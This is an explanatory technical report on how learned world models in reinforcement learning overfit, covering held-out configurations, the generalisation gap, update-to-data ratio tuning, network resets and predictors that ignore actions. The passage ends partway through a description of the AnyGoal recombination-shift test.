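# Overfitting in learned world models for reinforcement learning, and how held-out configurations reveal it

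## What a learned world model is and what it means to hold a configuration out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns from experience to choose actions that earn reward. A world model is a learned function that predicts the next observation or internal state of the agent's environment from the current one and an action. An agent with a world model can test actions in the model before taking them, which is useful when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), an overview of the field, traces the idea to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain builds a small-scale model of external reality and rehearses events in it. It also credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with bringing the idea into deep learning in 2018, through an agent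 that practised a car-racing game inside its own learned simulation.

A world model learns from a finite record of experience, and it can fit that record closely without learning how the environment works. This is called overfitting, which means that the model has low error on its training data but high error on other data. For a world model, the other data may be another minute of the same game or a maze with its walls in different places, and a model can predict the first well and the second badly.

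### States, actions and the training loss

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, such as the position and speed of every object. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that the agent does not know. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. The agent aims to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Often the agent receives only camera images, which may not show the whole state.

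A trajectory is the recorded sequence $(s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots)$ from one stretch of interaction. The behaviour policy is the person, program or earlier agent that chose the recorded actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains on trajectories that contain no rewards. It accepts both near-expert and exploratory behaviour policies, provided the recordings sufficiently cover the environment's dynamics.

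The transition model is the part of a world model that stands in for $P$. Fitting it is in principle ordinary supervised learning, as Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard (2023), in *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio*, point out, since each recorded step supplies both an input, the pair $(s_i,a_i)$, and the correct answer, the state $s_i'$ that followed. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and $N$ recorded steps, the simplest training loss is the mean squared error

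$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-s_i'\rVert^2 .$$

Many systems add a reward model, which predicts $r_t$ from the state in the same supervised way.

With images the details change a little. In LeWorldModel an encoder compresses each image $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next vector from $z_t$ and $a_t$. Researchers call such a compressed vector latent. The loss is

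$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

If the first term were the only one, the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this by pushing the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

In both formulas, each prediction starts from a real recorded state and goes one step ahead. To predict further ahead, an agent has to use a rollout, a multi-step prediction in which the model's outputs are fed back in as inputs. The model computes $\hat s_{t+1}=f_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, then $\hat s_{t+2}=f_\theta(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, and so on. An error in the first step becomes part of the input to the next, so errors tend to build up as the rollout gets longer, and a low one-step loss is only limited evidence that a 25-step rollout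 will be accurate.

Current world models differ mainly in what they predict. Latent predictors such as LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, predict only the compressed vector. In October 2026, AMI Labs, a company chaired by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, released H-JEPA, a layered latent predictor. Science and Technology Daily reports that H-JEPA raised planning success in a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%. Generative models produce the scene itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a generative model with 2 billion parameters that was trained on the video game Minecraft and generates video fast enough for a person to play inside it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's generative model of the same name as a real-time interactive simulation with sound. *Google's Genie 4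 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only selected trusted testers have access to the model, which limits who can run held-out tests on it.

### Planning at decision time

A world model can be used for model predictive control (MPC), in which the agent scores many action sequences in the model, executes the start of the best one, and plans again from wherever it ends up. Planners often search for a good sequence with the cross-entropy method, which alternates between random sampling and narrowing the sampling distribution. Maes and colleagues give the agent a picture of the goal.

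1. Encode the current image and the goal image into vectors $z_1$ and $z_g$.
2. Draw 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one.
3. Roll each candidate out in the model and compute its cost $\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal's vector.
4. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, the elites, and replace the mean and variance of the distribution with theirs.
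5. Return to the sampling step, for at most 30 rounds in Push-T (a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place) and 10 in the other environments. The final mean is the plan.
6. Execute the plan in the environment, observe the result, and start over.

The horizon $H$ is five model steps, each spanning five environment steps. A full search in Push-T therefore takes $300\times30\times5=45{,}000$ predictions for 25 steps of movement. MPC generally executes only the first part of a plan, but here the agent carries out all 25 steps before it observes the environment again, so prediction errors go uncorrected until then. The search can also settle on a local optimum, so it may miss the best sequence even with a perfect model.

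The sampling step matters most for overfitting because the planner ranks those 300 random sequences by the model's predictions, even though the behaviour policy may never have done anything like most of them.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Training in imagination means training a policy inside the world model instead of the environment, as the Dreamer agents do. Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4 in three phases, all from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In the first phase, they train the world model to predict video from past frames and actions. In the second, they add output layers, or heads, to the same network. One head imitates the players' actions for a given task, and another predicts the reward.

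Reinforcement learning happens in the third phase. Each imagined rollout starts from a real stretch of the recorded data. The policy head picks an action, the world model generates the next frame's representation, and the cycle repeats. The reward head labels each step with a reward, and a value head estimates the discounted sum of future rewards so the policy can account for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. Training makes an action more likely if the resulting return exceeds the value estimate and less likely if it falls short, with a penalty for straying far from the imitation policy. The world model stays frozen, and only the policy and value heads change.

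Hafner and colleagues then tested the trained agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning only from recorded data.

An agent trained in this way no longer needs the world model once it acts, so it can act quickly. But if the policy was trained on wrong rollouts, it keeps the resulting mistakes until someone retrains it, whereas under MPC every new plan at least starts from a fresh observation.

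### Configurations

In this report, a configuration is everything that is fixed within an episode but can differ between episodes, including the layout, physical constants, appearance and goal. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on an earlier Dreamer, notes that every Minecraft episode takes place in a unique, randomly generated world, so the terrain changes while the rules stay the same. "The environment" can therefore mean either the game or one of its worlds.

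The contextual Markov decision process makes this precise. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a tuple $(C,S,A,\mathcal M)$, where $C$ is a set of contexts, $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions that all contexts share, and $\mathcal M$ assigns to every context $c$ its own decision process

$$\mathcal M(c)=\bigl(S,\,A,\,P^{c}(s'\mid s,a),\,r^{c}(s),\,\rho^{c}\bigr),$$

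with its own transition probabilities, rewards and distribution $\rho^c$ of starting states. In one of their examples, blood sugar in diabetic patients follows different dynamics according to age and gender, and neither changes in the course of a measurement.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a slightly different version, in which the context is a part of the state that cannot change during an episode, so any transition from $(s,c)$ to $(s',c')$ with $c'\neq c$ has probability zero. The context can also determine how states turn into observations, so new colours or a new camera angle count as a new configuration even when the physics is the same. The agent may be able to observe the context, as with a maze layout in plain view, or it may not, as with floor friction, which shows only in how things slide. The survey treats ordinary randomness,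 such as a robot's chance of slipping at each step, as part of the transition probabilities and not as a configuration.

Holding a configuration out means splitting the contexts into a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$, and never training on trajectories from the test set. The standard example is Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels. Researchers train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

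### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training configurations and on held-out ones. For a world model $f$ with average prediction error $L(f,c)$ in configuration $c$, and for a policy $\pi$ with expected return $R(\pi,c)$, it takes the forms

$$G_{\text{error}}(f)=\mathbb E_{c\sim C_{\text{test}}}[L(f,c)]-\mathbb E_{c\sim C_{\text{train}}}[L(f,c)],$$

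$$G_{\text{return}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{c\sim C_{\text{train}}}[R(\pi,c)]-\mathbb E_{c\sim C_{\text{test}}}[R(\pi,c)].$$

The order of the terms differs because lower is better for error but not for return. A positive gap therefore means worse results on the held-out configurations in both cases.

A small gap does not by itself show that a policy or model is good. The survey warns that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero because it performs equally poorly everywhere, and that the test configurations may simply be easier or harder than the training ones. It recommends using the gap to supplement test performance, never to replace it. A latent predictor could even have a perfect gap and be useless. If its encoder collapsed and gave every image the same vector, its prediction error would be zero both in training and on held-out mazes. Errors in different models' latent spaces are also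 not on the same scale. These problems are a good reason to measure planning success alongside prediction error, as *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) does when it tests several kinds of world model on goals they were not trained for.

### Overfitting within one environment and across environments

Dorka and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overfitting. In intra-task overfitting, a model fits limited data from one fixed environment too closely and predicts new data from that environment badly. In inter-task overfitting, performance drops when the environment changes slightly. Their work addresses only intra-task overfitting, which they detect with separately recorded validation episodes.

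Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar distinction between within-task and out-of-task generalisation, but defined it differently. They count a test as within-task if only the simulator's random seed changes. In their Thrower task, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, the seed also sets the box's position for the episode, so a new position is a new configuration under the definition above. With five or more training seeds, the policy coped with unseen box positions. When the scene contained five boxes and the agent was told which one was the target, 100 training seeds were not enough, because the added variable multiplied the number of situations to learn. A claim that an agent "generalises within its task" therefore means little unless we know what the seed controls.

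### From new transitions to values outside the training range

Held-out sets can be put in a rough order by how much they change.

The mildest kind of split holds out single transitions. A researcher pools all recorded steps, shuffles them and sets some aside. Most of the held-out steps then closely resemble training steps from a fraction of a second earlier or later in the same trajectory, so a model can do well by interpolating.

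Holding out whole episodes removes near-duplicates between the training and test data, but the walls, the physics and usually the behaviour policy stay the same. Planning is often evaluated under similar conditions. Maes and colleagues draw each test's starting state from a trajectory in their offline dataset and use a later state from the same trajectory as the goal, 25 steps on in three of their environments. This ensures that the goal is reachable, but the behaviour policy has already travelled a route from that start to that goal, so success is weak evidence of how well planning would work in a changed environment.

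The next kind of test uses new configurations from the same generator, as in Procgen or a fresh Minecraft world. Memorizing particular layouts no longer helps, though the held-out layouts are statistically similar to the training ones. According to the survey, one weakness of these tests is that a new seed changes many things at once, so a poor score does not show which change caused it. The survey recommends environments that combine random generation with factors the researcher can set individually.

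The next kind of test depends on coverage, which is how much of the space of state and action combinations the training data contains. A large dataset can still have poor coverage. For a task called TwoRoom, Maes and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes averaging 92 steps, or about 920,000 steps in all, but the scripted behaviour policy always headed for the door and then for the target, with some noise. The data can include every position and every direction of movement but few cases of an agent moving away from the door before it has gone through. A recombination shift tests such cases, in which every state factor and action is familiar but their combination is rare or absent in training. Nam and colleagues point out that these cases need their own test because two predictors can agree on all the training data, and so have the same training accuracy, but disagree on the missing combinations.

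The last kind of held-out configuration uses values outside the training range, such as a heavier object than any in the data. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a test interpolation when its contexts lie within the limits of the training contexts and extrapolation when they lie outside. It also allows for a test that interpolates in one dimension and extrapolates in another.

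Dreamer 4 was evaluated with tests similar to the last two. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld. They then measured how accurately the model predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, whose blocks and colours look quite unlike the Overworld's. On a scale from 0 for a model trained without actions to 100 for one trained with all of them, it scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another. Most of the benefit of action data therefore carried over to scenery the model had seen only without actions. In an earlier trial, the model had seen no video of the Nether, and its predictions from Nether scenes were poor.

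The order follows the amount of change, which does not always match the difficulty. A model may handle a wall in an unfamiliar shade better than a familiar wall in an unfamiliar place. It is also unclear how much a failure under the largest changes should count against a model. Nam and colleagues argue that novel factors may demand more than we should expect even from a model that has learned reusable dynamics, and the survey notes that it is easy to construct environments where nothing learned in the training contexts applies to the test contexts.

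### A wall that moves

Consider a three-by-three grid, with cell $(x,y)$ in column $x$ from the left and row $y$ from the bottom. A wall fills the centre cell $(2,2)$. The agent occupies one of the other eight cells and can move up, down, left or right. If a move would take it off the grid or into the wall, it stays where it is. There are $8\times4=32$ pairs of position and action. Suppose the training trajectories cover all of them.

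Three different predictors can get all 32 cases right. The first is a lookup table that stores, for each position and action, the position that followed in training. The second is the true movement rule, which takes the layout as an input, adds the move to the position, and checks whether the new cell is free. The third is a rule with a fixed wall, which is intermediate between the other two. It adds moves correctly and respects the edges, but treats the centre as blocked whatever the layout. Any new episode in the same grid contains only these 32 cases, so all three predictors also have zero error on held-out episodes and a generalisation gap of zero.

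Then move the wall from the centre to $(2,1)$, the middle of the bottom row. There are again eight free cells and 32 cases.

| Predictor | Correct, held-out episodes in the same grid | Correct, wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 32 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Rule with a fixed wall | 32 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| True movement rule | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The lookup table has no entry for the four moves that start in the centre, where the agent has never been. It is wrong about the three moves into the centre, which are now possible, and about the two moves into $(2,1)$, which now fail. The rule with a fixed wall makes the same five errors and also wrongly predicts that an agent in the centre can step down into the new wall, but it gets the other three moves from the centre right.

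Even with a score of 23 out of 32, the lookup table can make a planner fail, because its errors occur where a plan has to pass. Suppose the agent stands in the bottom left corner and the goal is the bottom right. A planner using the table finds a two-step route, right and right again, but the agent walks into the wall and stays where it is. Replanning does not help, because neither the agent's position nor the table has changed, so the planner returns the same route. A planner using the true rule finds a four-step route through the open centre.

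More data from the first grid could not have distinguished the three predictors, because the wall never moved there and a network could ignore the layout without raising its training loss. With a single training grid, any other wall position also lies outside the training range, so the test is arguably too demanding. If the training data had included many grids with the wall in different places, the same test would have used a new configuration from the same generator, and ignoring the layout would already have raised the training loss. A large enough table, with a separate entry for every layout, position and action, could still match the true rule on all of those training grids, and only a layout kept out of training would distinguish the table from the rule.

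## Training too long on too little experience

All three predictors in the grid example perfectly predicted new episodes from their own grid. Real networks often fail to do this, because they have trained too many times on too few transitions. A network that keeps training on the same hour of play reproduces that hour more and more exactly, but past some point its predictions of the next hour get worse.

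The usual remedy in supervised learning is early stopping. A researcher measures the loss on a held-out validation set during training and stops when that loss begins to rise while the training loss is still falling. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) applies early stopping with a longer wait to world models for 26 Atari games. It checks each model every 1,000 updates and ends training after 100 checks without improvement.

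### Why early stopping fails when the data keep growing

Early stopping assumes that the dataset is complete, but an agent that learns online keeps adding to its dataset. It plays with its current policy, adds the new trajectories to a replay buffer (the store from which it draws training batches), updates the world model, improves the policy, and repeats. A model that has begun to overfit 10,000 steps of experience will need more training once the buffer holds 50,000. If training stopped permanently at the first rise in validation loss, the model would learn nothing from later experience.

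Dorka and colleagues point out that a badly fitted model leads to a bad policy, which then determines what data the agent collects next. If the model wrongly predicts that a corridor is a dead end, the agent may avoid it and never record the transitions that would correct the error. Validation data also go out of date, because episodes from an early policy contain few of the states that a skilled one reaches.

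### The update-to-data ratio

Online agents therefore usually control how fast the model trains, not when it stops. The update-to-data (UTD) ratio is

$$\text{UTD}=\frac{\text{gradient updates}}{\text{new environment steps}},$$

where a gradient update is one adjustment of the network's weights using one batch of data. A high ratio risks overfitting and a low one underfitting, in which the model predicts even its training data poorly. Dreamer agents often make less than one update per step, so it is easier to work with the inverse, the number of environment steps per update. Call this number $n$. A larger $n$ means less training.

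Most agents keep the ratio fixed. Dorka and colleagues object that finding a good value takes many complete training runs, and that the best value may change during a run, for instance when the agent reaches a new region and has new data to learn from. Their method, Dynamic Update-to-Data ratio (DUTD), adjusts $n$ during training. They applied it to DreamerV2 in Atari games and in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks.

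1. Start from DreamerV2's default, $n=16$ in Atari and $n=5$ in the Control Suite.
2. Act with the current policy, store the transitions in the replay buffer, and update the world model once every $n$ steps.
3. Every 100,000 steps, record 3,000 transitions from a few separate episodes and put them in a validation buffer, which the model never trains on.
4. Every 500 steps, compute the model's loss $L$ on the validation buffer.
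5. Compare $L$ with its value at the previous check. If it has fallen, assume underfitting and divide $n$ by 1.3. If it has risen or stayed the same, assume overfitting and multiply $n$ by 1.3.
6. Keep $n$ between 1 and 32 in Atari, and between 1 and 15 in the Control Suite.

For Atari, steps 5 and 6 amount to

$$n_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\max(n/1.3,\;1) & \text{if } L<L_{\text{previous}},\\ \min(1.3\,n,\;32) & \text{if } L\ge L_{\text{previous}}.\end{cases}$$

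Suppose $n$ is at its starting value of 16 and the validation loss rises at three checks in a row. The first rise takes $n$ to 20.8 and the second to 27.04. The third would take it to 35.15, but $n$ is capped at 32. Within 1,500 steps, the agent has halved its rate of training from about 31 updates per 500 steps to about 16. If the loss falls at the next check, $n$ drops to 24.6 and training speeds up again.

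The rule uses only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise caused by noise counts as much as a large one. New validation episodes can also shift the loss when the model has barely changed. These mistakes should do little harm, because the next check can reverse them. Dorka and colleagues tried factors from 1.1 to 1.5 in place of 1.3 and found that the results differed little.

### What DUTD did for DreamerV2

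The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Dorka and colleagues ran five random seeds per game and computed 95% bootstrap confidence intervals for the combined scores. Their main measure was the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. DUTD raised this mean by roughly 300% over the default DreamerV2.

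Most of that gain seems to have come from more training. DUTD's average $n$ was 3.91, against a default of 16, so it made roughly four times as many updates. In a search over six fixed settings, values of 2 and 4 did about as well as DUTD, so the default had been underfitting. Scores fell when $n$ was lowered from 2 to 1, which is evidence of overfitting.

The Control Suite is a better test of the timing because DUTD's average there was 5.84, close to the default of 5. With five seeds per task, DUTD matched or beat the default on every task, and it had a higher interquartile mean over the ten tasks that ran for two million frames. Agents with a fixed $n$ of 2 learned slightly faster but ended with lower scores. DUTD also helped when the researchers made the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, about three times too large or too small. This may be its most practical advantage,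 since few people can tune a robot over many complete training runs.

### Fixed ratios and regularisation in later agents

DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, also uses a fixed ratio by default, which its developers set to suit the amount of data each benchmark allows. DreamerV3's replay ratio is the number of time steps replayed in training for each step collected. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this differs from the usual definition, so the numbers need converting. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, each update uses 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps. The replay ratio of 128 on Atari 100k therefore means one update every 8 agent steps. On the full Atari benchmark, which allows 200 million frames, the ratio is 32, or one update every 32 agent steps.

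*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more updates helped DreamerV3, whose performance rose predictably with the replay ratio on two tasks, one of them the survival game Crafter. This seems to conflict with the drop that Dorka and colleagues saw at $n=1$, though the tasks differ and DreamerV3 has several new techniques for stabilising its losses. The result also covers only the ratios tested. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) found that medium replay ratios, from 64 to 512, gave better results, while very high and very low ones made training more volatile. An intermediate ratio may therefore still be best for DreamerV3, at least in some tasks.

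*Horizon Imagination* (2026), which builds a world model from a diffusion network, also follows a fixed schedule of 300 model updates for every 200 steps collected, a UTD ratio of 1.5. The model starts training only at the 25th such round, when the agent has gathered nearly 5,000 steps, so it never trains on only the first few hundred steps.

Regularisation can also limit overfitting by restricting how closely a network fits its data, for example by shrinking the weights (weight decay) or switching off random units (dropout). DreamerV3 uses neither. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) trained a world model with 5% dropout and found no immediate improvement in its accuracy. Keeping dropout on while the policy trained inside the model made the model's predictions less accurate, but it exposed the policy to many slightly different versions of the dynamics, and the policy did better in the real environment.

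### Early experience and the primacy bias

Updates made at the start of a run may do more harm than the same number made later, because the replay buffer is nearly empty. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages the rest of learning. In one experiment, heavy training on the first interactions severely impaired an agent for the rest of the run. In another, such an agent collected data that were adequate for learning, but it could not learn from them itself. The paper proposes periodically resetting some or all of the network's weights to random values while keeping the replay buffer.

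That work studied agents without a world model. In an agent with one, the bias could arise in either the model or the policy, and Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) tested each separately in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*. They used Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy on a mixture of real transitions and short rollouts from a learned model. By default, MBPO updates the model once every 250 steps and the policy 20 times per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, increasing the number of policy updates improved performance until it reached 80 per step. Model updates became harmful at a much lower frequency, with a clear drop in performance at one update every 50 steps, five times the default rate. The researchers suggest that the policy is safer because it trains on abundant, slightly noisy data from the model, whereas the model has only the real transitions.

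Resetting the policy made MBPO worse on Hopper, and resetting the model helped only when the model had been trained too often. The table gives average scores over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The DreamerV2 figures are interquartile means over 20 Control Suite tasks. Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot.

| Agent and task | Model updates, relative to default | Without model resets | With model resets |
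|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, 20 tasks | 1× | 687 (669–720) | 633 (621–649) |
| DreamerV2, 20 tasks | 5× | 617 (604–629) | 700 (674–728) |
| DreamerV2, 20 tasks | 10× | 534 (509–551) | 673 (660–687) |
| MBPO, Humanoid | 1× | 4,012 (3,885–4,311) | 3,123 (2,683–3,312) |
| MBPO, Humanoid | 5× | 3,546 (2,478–3,901) | 4,321 (3,894–4,784) |
| MBPO, Humanoid | 10× | 3,135 (2,916–3,289) | 4,104 (4,023–4,254) |

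Resets discarded useful learning at the default rate, and at higher rates they did little more than undo the harm from extra updates. DreamerV2's best score with resets was 700, but its interval overlaps that of the plain agent at the default rate, and it took five times as many model updates. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, resets did not improve the score at any of the four rates tested.

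Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found no benefit from resetting the world model on six Control Suite tasks where MBPO never did better than a random policy. Resetting the whole model every 20,000 steps made no visible difference, and neither did resetting it less often. Resetting the policy and value networks helped on three of the tasks, but the same resets worked better for Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free algorithm that MBPO builds on.

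Overfitting probably didn't cause the failures on those six tasks, because the model predicted even its training data badly. On the hopper tasks, its error was larger than the quantities it was predicting. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), by the same two researchers, traced the failures to two design choices. MBPO's model predicted rewards and state changes together without putting them on a common scale, so it learned the rewards poorly. It also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions more uncertain on these tasks. Correcting both let MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic on five of seven tasks where it had failed. Since a reset cannot fix a model that never fitted its data, it is worth checking the training error before treating a poor world model for overfitting.

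Researchers have also moved away from explaining the primacy bias as early overfitting, according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They now focus on causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input and weights that grow too large. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeats the original experiment of training heavily on a few early samples, and focuses on value estimates that diverge. Both papers concern reinforcement learning in general, so it is still unclear how far these causes explain the world-model results.

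Resets also raise the question of how much an agent should forget. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied environments whose dynamics change during training. Training only on recent data improved returns after a large permanent change, but older data became useful again when earlier dynamics returned. An agent that keeps returning to the same few configurations therefore has a reason to keep its old trajectories.

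### What validation in the same environment misses

DUTD's validation episodes are new, but they come from the training environment and the agent's own policy. The lookup table for the three-by-three grid only memorises one layout, yet its validation loss falls to zero as it fills up. DUTD would treat each fall as a sign of underfitting and train the table more. The validation loss would also not reveal that a model relies on the behaviour policy's habits. If the agent nearly always brakes before a bend, a model that ignores the brake and predicts slowing down there will score well on both training and validation episodes.

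The choice of loss further limits what the check can measure. For DreamerV2, Dorka and colleagues used the image reconstruction loss because they guessed that images are the hardest and most important thing to predict. But a Dreamer agent reconstructs each image from a latent state that its encoder computed partly from that same image. A low loss therefore shows that the model can compress and reconstruct unfamiliar frames, which is easier than predicting them several steps ahead.

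Changing the policy can make the test harder. Qiao and colleagues measured their model's error on transitions from a separately trained, near-optimal agent, and found that resets reduced it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) freezes an agent's final world model, trains a new policy inside it, and tests that policy in the real game. The new policy may try actions that the old one had stopped taking, and as the title suggests, a strong agent can have a weak world model. For DreamerV3, the extra training takes about two and a half hours per game on one graphics card, so the test is practical, but it doesn't change the game itself.

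A researcher could also run DUTD on validation episodes from other layouts, but those layouts would then influence training through the choice of $n$. A fair final test would need a third set of layouts that was not used to train the model or choose $n$.

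## Predicting what the demonstrator usually does instead of what the action does

If the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action in a given state, a world model can predict the next state well without using the action. Such a model is useless for planning, which requires comparing the outcomes of different actions from the same state. Testing on new layouts may not reveal this problem, because the demonstrator may behave the same way in every layout.

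### A worked example

An agent stands at position $s$ on a line. The action $a$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the next position is $s'=s+a$. Wherever the agent is, the demonstrator chooses $+1$ in 95% of cases and $-1$ in the other 5%.

Consider a predictor that ignores the action and always predicts a move of $m$. Under squared error, the best $m$ is the average move in the data:

$$m=0.95\times(+1)+0.05\times(-1)=0.90 .$$

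Its error on the training data is

$$0.95\,(1-0.90)^2+0.05\,(-1-0.90)^2=0.0095+0.1805=0.19 .$$

A planner's random candidates contain about as many $-1$s as $+1$s. On an even mixture, the same predictor has an error of

$$0.5\,(1-0.90)^2+0.5\,(-1-0.90)^2=0.005+1.805=1.81 ,$$

which is more than nine times as large. Predicting no movement at all would have given an error of only 1, and the true rule has zero error in both cases. Yet the test contains no new positions and no new actions.

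When used in a planner, this predictor predicts the same end point for every candidate action sequence. If the goal is to the left, moving left and moving right get the same score, so the planner picks between them at random.

If the demonstrator chooses $+1$ with probability $p$, the training error is $4p(1-p)$ and the error on an even mixture is $1+(2p-1)^2$.

| How often the demonstrator chooses +1 | Error on the training data | Error on evenly mixed actions |
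|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 |

The more consistent the demonstrator, the better the predictor looks in training and the worse it does on mixed actions.

At 95%, the true rule still has the lower training loss, so a network that trains for long enough should in principle find it. But the possible gain is small, and in a real task it competes with everything else the network has to predict. LeWorldModel's predictor also begins by ignoring the action and has to learn to use it, because the action enters through weights that Maes and colleagues set to zero at the start to keep training stable.

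At 100%, the training loss cannot distinguish the two models, since both have zero error on every transition the demonstrator can produce. Nam and colleagues state this case formally. If the true dynamics are $T^{*}(z,a)$ and the demonstrator always takes action $\pi_E(z)$ in state $z$, then the predictor

$$\hat T(z,a)=T^{*}\bigl(z,\pi_E(z)\bigr)$$

fits the data perfectly whatever action it receives. They also show what kind of test would catch it. If two familiar actions lead from the same state to different outcomes, a predictor that gives one answer for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

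When the demonstrator does vary, a model that ignores the action can at best learn the average over the demonstrator's choices,

$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da .$$

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the same averaging in video predictors without an action input, and notes that this limits their use for planning. A model with an action input can have the same limitation.

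### What reweighting and more data can repair

If the rare action appears in the data, one repair is to give it more weight in the loss. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) weight each training example by an estimate of $\nu(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $\nu$ is a policy that chooses all actions equally often. In the example above, each $+1$ gets a weight of $0.5/0.95\approx0.53$ and each $-1$ a weight of $0.5/0.05=10$. The best predictor that ignores the action then has $m=0$ and a weighted error of 1, about five times its error without the weights. Kim and colleagues cap the weights because a few enormous ones would make training unstable. If the demonstrator never takes an action, there are no examples of it to reweight, so someone has to collect new data.

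Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*. They score a model by how much its prediction error falls when it receives the action, and show that this score cannot exceed $I(A;S'\mid S)$, the mutual information between the action and the next state given the current state, under the policy that chose the actions. In the example, this quantity is the uncertainty in the demonstrator's choice, which is 1 bit for an even mixture, 0.29 bits when the demonstrator picks one action 95% of the time, and zero when the demonstrator never varies. The bound applies only to actions drawn from that policy, so a network with the right assumptions built in could still extrapolate correctly to other actions.

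More demonstrations of the same kind may add little. Bateman and colleagues trained video models on 3,000 and on 300,000 expert episodes of Push-T, a block-pushing task, and tested how well each model predicted the results of a weaker policy's actions. The pusher score, which measures how much of the pusher's true position the prediction recovered, rose only from 0.267 to 0.275 with the larger dataset, which was within the error margins. The block score rose more, from 0.322 to 0.400. Adding 500 episodes collected to vary the effects of actions to the smaller dataset raised its pusher score to 0.485.

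### How AnyGoal defines and checks a recombination shift

AnyGoal, which Nam and colleagues released in October 2026, tests for this failure by changing the goal but not the dynamics. A new goal requires different actions in familiar states.

Suppose the state consists of factors $z_1,\dots,z_K$, such as the pusher's position and the block's angle. Let $\mathcal Z_k$ be the set of values that factor $k$ takes anywhere in training, $\mathcal A$ the set of training actions, and $\mathcal C_{\text{train}}$ the set of complete combinations that occur together. The set of all possible combinations is

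$$\mathcal C^{\times}=\mathcal Z_1\times\dots\times\mathcal Z_K\times\mathcal A .$$

A test is a recombination shift if the dynamics are unchanged and

$$\mathcal C_{\text{test}}\subseteq\mathcal C^{\times},\qquad \mathcal C_{\text{test}}\not\subseteq\mathcal C_{\text{train}} .$$

In Push-T, moving away from a distant block is a rare combination, because experts usually move towards it.

To confirm that each factor is familiar, Nam and colleagues compare its values in the test episodes with those in training and require all of the following.

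1. At least 99% of the test values lie between the training minimum and maximum in every coordinate. (The paper's main text requires this of all values, its appendix of 99%.) Angles skip this check because they wrap around.
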